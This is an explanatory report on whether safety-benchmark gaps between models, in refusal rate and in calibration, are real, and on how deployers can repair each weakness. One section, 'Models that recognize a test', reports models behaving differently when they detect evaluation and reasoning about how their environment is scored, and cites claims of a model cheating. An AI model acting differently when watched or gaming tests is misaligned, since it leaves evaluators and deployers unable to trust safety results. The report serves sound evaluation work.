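One model may lead on refusal rate and another on calibration. The deployer has to trade one measure off against the other only if both leads are real. If one lead would disappear with different prompts, a different judge or a second run, the models are effectively tied on that measure, and the deployer can choose based on the other.

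### Sampling error in refusal rates

A different list of prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different refusal rate, and the shorter the list, the larger the difference is likely to be. For an observed rate p on n prompts, a common 95% range is the Wilson interval, which works well for rates close to 100%:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the gap between two models, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

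(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

| Prompts | Model A, observed 97% | Model B, observed 88% | Gap, observed 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.5% to 99.0% | 80.2% to 93.0% | 1.8 to 16.2 points |
| 1,000 | 95.7% to 97.9% | 85.8% to 89.9% | 6.7 to 11.3 points |

With 100 prompts, the interval for the gap between the two models excludes zero, so the result is not a tie even though their individual intervals overlap. But the gap's interval is very wide, and Model B could be almost as good as Model A or 16 points worse. If the true rates are 97% and 88%, about three in ten 100-prompt tests would show no clear difference. With 1,000 prompts, the buyer can trust both the direction of the gap and its rough size. Smaller gaps need longer tests. Separating 97% from 95% would take about 740 prompts even if the results came out at exactly those rates.

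Testers usually give both models the same prompts, which allows a sharper comparison. Prompts that both models refuse or both answer don't help rank them, so the tester can count only those on which they differ. On 100 prompts, Model A fails 3 and Model B fails 12. If Model A's three failures are all among Model B's twelve, the models differ on nine prompts and Model A does better on all nine. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 0.4% of the time. If no failures overlap, the split is 12 to 3, and the chance rises to about 3.5%.

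Overlapping margins can also be misleading for real models. On Scale AI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's harm score is 13.4 ± 1.4 and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 16.4 ± 2.0, so the margins overlap slightly. But the difference is 3.0 points, and its margin is √(1.4² + 2.0²), or about 2.4. If the published margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the difference is probably real. Some doubt remains because five models make ten pairs, and the more pairs a buyer compares, the more likely it is that one will differ by luck.

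Many benchmarks don't provide enough information for a reader to do this arithmetic. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that they typically report a single figure with no confidence interval. A pass/fail rate is the main or only measure for 79% of them, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. They prefer that evaluators call such a rate an "observed frequency" rather than a probability of unsafe behavior, because it describes how well a model resists certain prompts, not how often people will send them. They estimate that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk once real-world use is included.

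### Sampling error in calibration

Chance can make a refusal rate too high or too low, but it tends to push calibration error up. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated. In a group of nₖ answers at confidence cₖ, the share that turn out right will still miss cₖ by luck, and the average squared miss is cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ. Weighting each group by its size and adding them up gives

expected squared calibration error = (1/n) × Σₖ cₖ(1 − cₖ)

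The group sizes cancel, so the result depends on the number of questions, n, and on how many groups the answers fall into, since each group adds a term. The table gives the typical calibration error, in percentage points, of a perfectly calibrated model. The ten groups have confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

| Questions | One group, at 95% | Two groups, at 95% and 50% | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
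| 100 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Model B's calibration error of 1.8 points on 100 questions is therefore lucky, since even a perfectly calibrated model using the same two confidence levels would typically get 5.5. If Model B's true accuracies are the ones in the example, its error would typically be about 6 points on a new set of 100 questions and about 2.5 on a set of 1,000. Model A's would stay near 15, so the two models' calibration ranking wouldn't change.

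The problem is worse for a model that uses the whole range of confidence. On 100 questions, it could be perfectly calibrated and still have a measured calibration error of 13 points, hardly better than Model A's. Short tests therefore favor models like Model A, whose confidence never varies. Merging groups reduces the noise but can hide real errors that cancel out. Humanity's Last Exam is long enough to bring the ten-group figure down to 2.6 points, so luck can't explain the gap there between the models with calibration errors of 20 and 51.

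### Format and choice of benchmark

More questions won't help if the result depends on how they are asked. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered study of this problem, with the hypotheses and main analysis fixed before data collection. The study tested six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, refusal, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and organize its calls.

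A February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported the first results. The paper's October revision changed the main figures.

| Finding | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by choice of benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Safe answers on the bias test, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers on the bias test, open-ended | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Reliability of a composite score | 0.000 | 0.251 |
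| 95% interval for that reliability | 0.000 to 0.752 | 0.000 to 0.879 |

Among other corrections, the revision excludes 2,000 sycophancy records that were labeled Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also describes the format experiment as exploratory, whereas the post had called it preregistered and confirmatory.

Most of the variance explained by the benchmark reflects differences in difficulty, and a harder test lowers every model's score without reordering the models. The test changes rankings through the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning how far a model's relative position depends on which test it takes. This interaction explains 1.9% of the variance, compared with 1.5% for overall differences between models. Both figures are small because most of the variance lies between individual answers. The benchmark a buyer consults therefore affects the ranking at least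 as much as any general difference in safety.

The reliability coefficient, G, puts this into one number:

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance between models that would persist across benchmarks and scaffolds of this kind. E is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds chosen, after averaging over them. G is roughly the correlation to expect between this composite and another built from a fresh set of similar tests. If G is 1, the two composites would agree completely, and if it is 0, the first would not help predict the second.

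With an interval from 0 to 0.879, the composite could be worthless or very good, and the five models in this part of the analysis are too few to tell which. The February post went too far in concluding that no composite of these benchmarks has any reliability. The revised paper makes the weaker and better claim that nobody should base a deployment decision on a composite whose reliability is this uncertain. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, instead of four of each, would raise G to about 0.51.

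A low G also doesn't discredit the individual tests, because the four benchmarks cover different properties and their average was unlikely to be very stable. A buyer comparing Models A and B on refusal needs to know whether several refusal tests agree, which G doesn't measure.

Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers on the same questions raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3% and lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 85.4% to 76.2%. These differences reflect changes in both format and scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

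Format also seemed to reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on sycophancy by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended answers. The comparison used only 70 questions, each asked in two ways. If those count as 70 independent results, each 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 or 16 points. In the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5%. The 30-point swing is too large to be luck, so format probably mattered more for Opus, but the order under multiple choice seems to depend on which questions are used.

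Scaffolds can change a model's refusal rate. One of the three, called map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the results. Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2% with map-reduce, a bigger drop than the gap between Models A and B. The other two scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than a point. Gringras warns that all three are simpler than commercial products and that the study didn't cover dangerous capabilities. The test software was also built largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The map-reduce result holds when that model is excluded, but an independent replication would still be useful.

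### What a refusal score contains

Even a test devoted to refusal may measure more than one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited Stanford's HELM Safety index using its results for 81 models. Four of the index's five benchmarks concern harmful requests. Three of them are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% under a strict rule that passed a reply only if two judges both gave it a perfect score. Stanford AIMS Lab classes HarmBench as saturated too, so whether a test can still distinguish between models may depend on the score required to pass.

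The researchers then asked whether one underlying tendency to refuse could explain which AI models passed which items. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with a single scale had a prediction error of 0.322 (log loss, where lower is better), compared with 0.258 for one with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Copyright stood out most, and the researchers suggest this is because reproducing a song lyric depends heavily on whether the AI model memorized it, not only on its willingness to refuse.

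Copyright requests make up a quarter of the HarmBench items in the audit, so they alone could account for Model B's whole deficit on a test with this mix.

The mix can also distort comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, 13 items still favored one company's models over the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. This is consistent with the combined score creating the differences, but doesn't prove it, because the finer matching uses the same items being tested and could hide a real difference between the companies.

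### Repeated runs and different judges

A model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open-weight models each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, varying the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and the random seed, which fixes the random draws. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts.

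At temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable word, 5% to 12% of labels still changed, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

This instability matters more for individual prompts than for an overall refusal rate. Llama's label changed on 27.3% of prompts, or about 239. Even if each of those were equally likely to be refused or not, chance would normally move the total by only about 15 prompts, or 1.7 points, which is too little to explain a nine-point gap on a test of that size. But a buyer who cares about ten prompts on nerve agents should run each of them many times. The four models have at most 12 billion parameters, and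 larger ones may be more consistent.

Changing the judge can distort the results more, depending on what it has to judge. The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal rates but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on replies with disclaimers or indirect help, where it is unclear what counts as harmful.

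The tenfold difference is only one percentage point. Models A and B differ by nine points even on the harshest assumption, so a one-point shift wouldn't reverse them. It could easily reorder two models that both comply less than 1% of the time. On OR-Bench, for example, Llama-3-8B's rate is 0.30% ± 0.42 and Qwen-2.5-7B's is 0.16% ± 0.31, so their error ranges already overlapped before the judge was changed.

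One of the researchers also checked 50 replies on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. The researcher could agree with at most one judge on each reply, so those numbers can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50. The check is therefore weak evidence that the first judge is better.

Searching replies for typical refusal phrases is a cruder way to score them, and even riskier. Gringras compared this method with a language-model judge on 11,622 replies. Their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one measure of how DeepSeek V3.2 handled borderline requests, the phrase search showed a fall of 14.2 points, while the judge showed a rise of 3.6.

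### Models that recognize a test

A model's behavior may also depend on what a test appears to be checking. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI published on November 3. When OpenAI told GPT-6.1 Sol that a safety test was checking whether it respected warnings, the model succeeded 92% of the time. When OpenAI said the same test was checking resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), the model succeeded 18% of the time.

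The 74-point swing is the difference between results under two explicit hints, so it doesn't estimate the error in an ordinary test, where nobody states the aim, but it does show how much a model's guess about the aim could matter. OpenAI has published an example of such a guess, in which a model speculates that its environment may be scoring for certain keywords. METR (2026) also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

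Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. According to Brinsa, all six models in OpenAI's study looked less safe in tests than they were in actual use. It is also hard to tell how often models recognize a test, because they can do so without saying it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for safety, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's own system card warns against taking comfort in such a drop.

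Test recognition can change a ranking only if it affects one model more than another. If it raised both models' refusal rates by five points, their order would stay the same. But if it improved only Model A's behavior, some or all of that model's nine-point lead could disappear in actual use.

### Whether calibration tests have the same problems

Calibration tests have known answers, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as harmful. They still have most of the other problems, and question difficulty is an additional problem specific to them.

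Suppose Models A and B take an easier test on which each gets 95 of 100 answers right. Model A always gives 95% confidence, so its calibration error is now zero. Model B gives 95% confidence to 90 answers and gets 87 right, and gives 50% to the other 10 and gets 8 right. Its calibration error is about 9.6 points, nearly all of it because its confidence in those ten answers was too low. The ranking has reversed although neither model has changed how it assigns confidence. A model that always gives high confidence will score badly on a very hard test but can look perfectly calibrated on an easy one. A buyer should therefore measure calibration on questions about as hard as the ones real users ask.

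Question format affects calibration error by changing accuracy. If open-ended questions lowered both models' accuracy by the 9.2 points that Gringras found on MMLU, and their stated confidence stayed the same, Model A's calibration error would rise from 15 to about 24 points and Model B's from 1.8 to about 11. Model B would still be better calibrated, but a buyer who compared Model A's multiple-choice result with Model B's open-ended one would see a gap of 4 points instead of 13.

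Recognizing a test could make a model state lower confidence or abstain more often, though it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Either change would improve the model's calibration if it is normally overconfident. None of the test-awareness experiments described here measured stated confidence, so the size of this effect is unknown. Exam questions are usually easy to recognize, so the effect may not be small.

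### Checks before treating a reversal as real

A buyer can run the cheapest checks on published results and keep the rest for the two or three models still in contention.

1. Calculate an interval for the gap in refusal rate, not just for each model. With access to the replies, count only the prompts on which the models differ.
2. Compare each calibration error with what a perfectly calibrated model would get by luck on that many questions, and see whether the order holds with fewer or more groups.
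3. Look at the refusal results by type of request. If copyright or another minor category produces most of the gap, the models may be tied on the requests that matter.
4. Find a second test of the same property. Agreement between two refusal tests is worth more than a very precise result on one.
5. Have a judge from another developer score the replies again, and read the ones on which the two judges disagree.
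6. Repeat both tests in the planned deployment, with its system prompt, scaffold and temperature. Use prompts that resemble real traffic, which are also harder for a model to recognize as a test.

If only one difference passes these checks, the buyer can choose on that measure and treat the other as a tie. Models A and B would pass the first two checks with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the clearest real conflict among the current models, pass the first check because their harm scores differ by 6.1 points, with a margin of about 2.6. The second check can't be done for them, because the figures compared here include their hallucination rates but not their calibration errors. OpenAI's model also did better than a related Google model in Gray Swan's separate misuse tests, which partly meets the fourth check.

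## Which weakness can be repaired after a model has been chosen

A deployed system includes instructions, filters and people who check the output, as well as the model. If the deployer can easily correct a weakness outside the model, that weakness should count for less in the choice. Each side can argue, and is partly right, that the weakness the other side worries about is the easy one to fix. Someone who wants a minimum refusal rate can argue that Model A's overconfidence can be fixed by adjusting its stated confidence. Someone who puts calibration first can argue that a filter would stop most of the harmful requests that Model B lets through.

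### Adjusting stated confidence

The standard cheap repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. It divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number T, the temperature. If the model gives option i a raw score of zᵢ, the adjusted probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together, so the model sounds less sure. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's preferred answer does too. A deployer finds T in four steps:

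1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to the ones users will ask.
2. Record the raw scores the model gives on them.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average of −ln(p), where p is the adjusted probability of the right answer.
4. Apply that T to every later answer.

Model A's buyer sees only a stated confidence, but can apply the same method to its odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Their logarithms are about 2.94 and 1.39, so a temperature of 2.94/1.39, or about 2.12, turns every 95% into 80%. Model A is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error falls from 15 points to zero. For Model B, a temperature of about 1.15 turns 95% into 92.9% and leaves 50% unchanged, which removes its small error.

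Most of Model B's advantage remains after this repair, as the earlier split of the Brier score showed, because Model A still gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, would still call such a model uncalibrated for practical purposes. That seems a little harsh. If the repaired confidence is an accurate 80%, the clinic in the earlier cost example would know that one answer in five is wrong. That is reason enough to check every answer if staff have the time, although they wouldn't know which to check first.

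The adjustment also depends on the questions used to set it. With 100 questions, the deployer would know Model A's accuracy only to within about 8 points, and with 1,000 to within about 2.5. If the questions later become easier, the adjustment can make calibration worse. On the easier test described in the previous section, Model A's original 95% was exactly right, so the adjusted 80% would be 15 points too low.

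Another option that needs no special access is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) object in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that a badly overconfident model will keep repeating the same wrong answer, and that every extra attempt adds to the cost.

### Repairs that change the model

Three newer methods do more, but the deployer needs access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The simplest is merging. Post-training usually makes a model less well calibrated than its base model, so Hu, Minixhofer and Collier blend the two models' weights. This requires no further training and can run without specialized chips. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, with accuracy and mean absolute calibration error measured on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The last column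 is a safety score from ToxiGen, a test of hateful text, where higher is better.

| Share of the finished model in the blend | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 2.4 points | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 26.5 points | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 43.0 points | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (finished model) | 39.8% | 53.3 points | 77.1% | 86.4 |

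An even blend of the base model and the finished model is more accurate than either and has half the finished model's calibration error, but on ToxiGen it loses all the safety that post-training added. Even a 10% share of the base model lowers safety by 28 points while improving calibration by 10. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal of dangerous requests, so the effect on those could be smaller or larger. A buyer who chose Model A for its refusals should still be very wary of this repair.

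The researchers claim, as some reassurance, that no blend is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support this, since every blend of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly below its base model on ToxiGen. The comparison is also the wrong one for a deployer, who would otherwise use the finished model.

Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training instead. They studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, in models that write out their reasoning before choosing an option. They measured confidence as the probability of the final choice. In samples from three Qwen3 models on two tasks, at least 94% of answers had confidence above 99%.

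To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer at least 92% of the time and was usually still almost certain of it. The final choice apparently just follows from where the reasoning ended, so its probability is very weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. Temperature scaling has little useful information to rescale in such a model, for the same reason as in Model A.

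One remedy adds a separate training signal for the final choice. When the answer is right, training pushes its probability toward 100%. When the answer is wrong, training pushes the probabilities of all the options toward an even split. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this cut calibration error by 3 to 8 points across three models and four datasets, while accuracy changed by −2.7 to +2.5 points. The improvement held on the two datasets the models had not trained on, though these contained the same kinds of task as the training data.

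Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. The model's mean absolute calibration error, averaged over seven tasks, fell from 16.3 points to 3.4. Its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, meaning that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't provide this second improvement, which Model A needs.

For open questions, the researchers got the confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct:

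confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

The effect of fine-tuning depended on the training examples. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions supplied with a set of math problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Xie and colleagues also built a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the repaired model, the system got 95% of the possible accuracy gain by looking up documents for 58% of the questions. The original model's confidence was so bunched at the extremes that raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased lookups from 25% to 31%. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, and the researchers warn that the model's confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

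Neither of these training studies measured whether the model still refused harmful requests afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless questions weakened refusals in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, so a deployer who retrains a model to improve its calibration should repeat the refusal tests.

Many buyers can't use any of the three methods, because they pay for access to a closed model and never get its weights. They may not get token probabilities either. Yaldiz and colleagues consider these mostly available even from paid services, but Xie and colleagues caution that some services don't provide them.

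### Filters on requests and replies

A deployer can add refusals without changing the model. A request filter checks the prompt and can block it before the model answers, and a reply filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, can do both. OpenAI's Moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, and the deployer decides what to block.

Let r be the model's refusal rate and o its over-refusal rate. Suppose the filter catches a share f of the harmful requests that the model would have answered, and blocks a share g of the harmless ones. Then

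new refusal rate = r + (1 − r) × f

new over-refusal rate = o + (1 − o) × g

Model B refuses 88% of harmful requests. With a filter that catches three-quarters of the rest, it would reach 97%, the same as Model A. If the filter also blocked 2% of harmless requests, Model B's over-refusal rate would rise from 3% to about 5%.

The value of f can differ from the catch rate a filter's maker would advertise, because the filter may miss the same harmful requests that Model B would answer. Suppose a filter catches 90% of all harmful requests. If its mistakes are independent of Model B's, the combined refusal rate is 98.8%. If Model B would answer everything the filter misses, the combined rate is only 90%. A deployer therefore has to test the filter together with the model it will protect.

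Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, describe a filter that looks at the model's first reply before deciding whether to step in. It works like this:

1. The model replies, and a program records whether the reply is a refusal.
2. Fixed rules score the prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.
3. For the rest, a small classifier estimates whether the model should refuse, using the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt.
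4. If the score is high and the model answered, RISA substitutes a standard refusal. If the score is low and the model refused, RISA asks it to try again. Otherwise the first reply stands.

The classifier's score is adjusted with a method closely related to temperature scaling before RISA uses it, so a calibration method helps repair refusal. The researchers tested three small models, and the table gives the share of prompts refused before and after RISA.

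| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | Do-Not-Answer (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% to 90% | 63% to 86% | 26% to 24% | 12% to 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% to 98% | 50% to 94% | 4% to 8% | 4% to 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% to 95% | 55% to 92% | 55% to 46% | 7% to 13% |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 12 to 44 points in every case, including on XSTest. The effect on harmless prompts was mixed. Qwen3-4B improved on OR-Bench and Llama-3.2-3B got worse on XSTest, but the other four changes were not statistically clear.

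Chang and colleagues explain that the repair works better for adding refusals than for removing them, because substituting a standard refusal always works, while undoing a refusal works only if the model answers on the second try. RISA had Qwen3-4B retry 84 of the OR-Bench prompts it had refused, but refusals fell by only about 18, so most retries must have ended in another refusal.

The large gains on harmful prompts also overstate how much safer the models became. Llama-3.2-3B did become safer on HarmBench, where its harmful compliance rate fell from 29% to 2%. But on Do-Not-Answer, none of the models had given harmful content more than 3% of the time to begin with, so most of the new refusals replaced harmless replies.

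RISA makes replies take up to 10% longer, not counting the time needed to score the prompt. It left every answer to a set of math problems unchanged and lowered accuracy on science and math questions by less than a point. But buyers of a closed model can't install it, because it reads the model's internal activity. They would have to use an outside filter or hope the seller runs something similar.

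### The model's refusal rate and the service's

Some sellers already run filters, so a published refusal rate may describe the service rather than the model. In the RefusalBench study, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Language models acting as judges assigned most of these codes, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of a filter.

Weidener and colleagues have more direct evidence from the 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse. Anthropic's four models refused all 300 times, but every refusal was reported as blocked by a content filter, so the test can't show what the models would have done on their own. When the researchers varied the system prompt, the two Anthropic models in that check still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. This also fits a filter that is largely unaffected by the deployer's instructions, though a firmly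 trained model might behave the same way.

A filter could explain the entire gap in refusal rates between Models A and B. Suppose Model A without its seller's filter also refuses 88% of harmful requests, and the filter catches three-quarters of the rest. The published rate would be 97%. If Model B's 88% came from a test without any filter, the buyer would be comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and Model B might do just as well with a similar filter.

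A buyer should test the exact service it plans to use, because the same model may refuse less through another company's service, and a seller can change its filter without changing the model's name. The buyer can't remove a filter that the seller runs. It can add refusals to a permissive service, but it has no comparable way to repair one that refuses too many harmless requests.

### When a model can predict its own refusals

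People can also review the requests on which a model's refusals are least predictable. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tests how well models can identify these requests themselves. Each model predicted whether it would refuse 300 requests in three wordings, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then received each request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction.

| Model | All predictions correct | Share at the highest confidence | Correct at the highest confidence |
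|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% |

A person who reviewed the 15% of requests on which Claude was less confident would see about two-thirds of its wrong predictions. Reviewing the 21% on which Llama was least confident would catch only about 6% of its wrong predictions. Llama's predictions were worse when it was most confident, so using its confidence to choose requests for human review would send reviewers to the wrong cases.

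Llama could tell the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Claude could, by a measure that ignores any general leaning toward "yes" or "no". But it predicted refusal far too often and was too sure of those predictions. Even Claude was right only about 78% of the time on requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which are the ones a deployer would most want to catch.

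This kind of routing needs only ordinary access and one extra call per request. But the model predicts whether it will answer, not whether it should. If Model B confidently predicts that it will answer a dangerous request, and then does, the prediction was correct and nobody reviews the case. Routing can reduce inconsistent refusals, but it won't correct a model that consistently answers requests it should refuse.

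### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Access needed | Main cost | If the questions or users change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Stated confidence or token probabilities | Questions with known answers for each task | Confidence may be wrong again |
| Merging | Weights of the base and finished models | Lost safety, and new tests | Not tested on new users |
| Retraining for calibration | Weights and token probabilities | Training, and new refusal tests | Held on similar tasks in one study |
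| Outside filter | Control of requests and replies | More over-refusal, and some delay | Attackers can look for gaps |
| RISA | Internal activity and control of replies | About 1,500 labeled prompts for each model | Leaves unfamiliar prompts alone |

Someone who buys access to a closed model can realistically use only temperature scaling or an outside filter, so Model B's weakness looks easier to repair than Model A's. A filter adds a second judgment about which requests are dangerous, but temperature scaling adds no information about which of Model A's answers are wrong. The methods that might add it require the model's weights. A deployer who has the weights therefore has less reason to prefer Model B, provided that retraining Model A doesn't damage its refusals.

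A filter is a less reliable repair if users are hostile, because attackers adapt to it, and Chang and colleagues tested RISA only on fixed lists of prompts. A temperature setting doesn't have this problem, since factual questions may become harder or easier but not in response to the setting. If attackers reduced the filter's catch rate on Model B's failures from 75% to 25%, the combined refusal rate would drop from 97% to 91%. Model A with a filter that also caught 25% of its failures would refuse almost 98%. In that case, a buyer who needs a very high refusal rate would still do better to start with Model A.

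Deployers can also notice more easily when a calibration repair has stopped working. Many wrong answers are eventually discovered, so a deployer can compare the model's past confidence with how often it was right and set a new temperature. When a filter misses a harmful reply, the person who wanted it usually doesn't complain, so the deployer has to keep testing the filter with new attacks.
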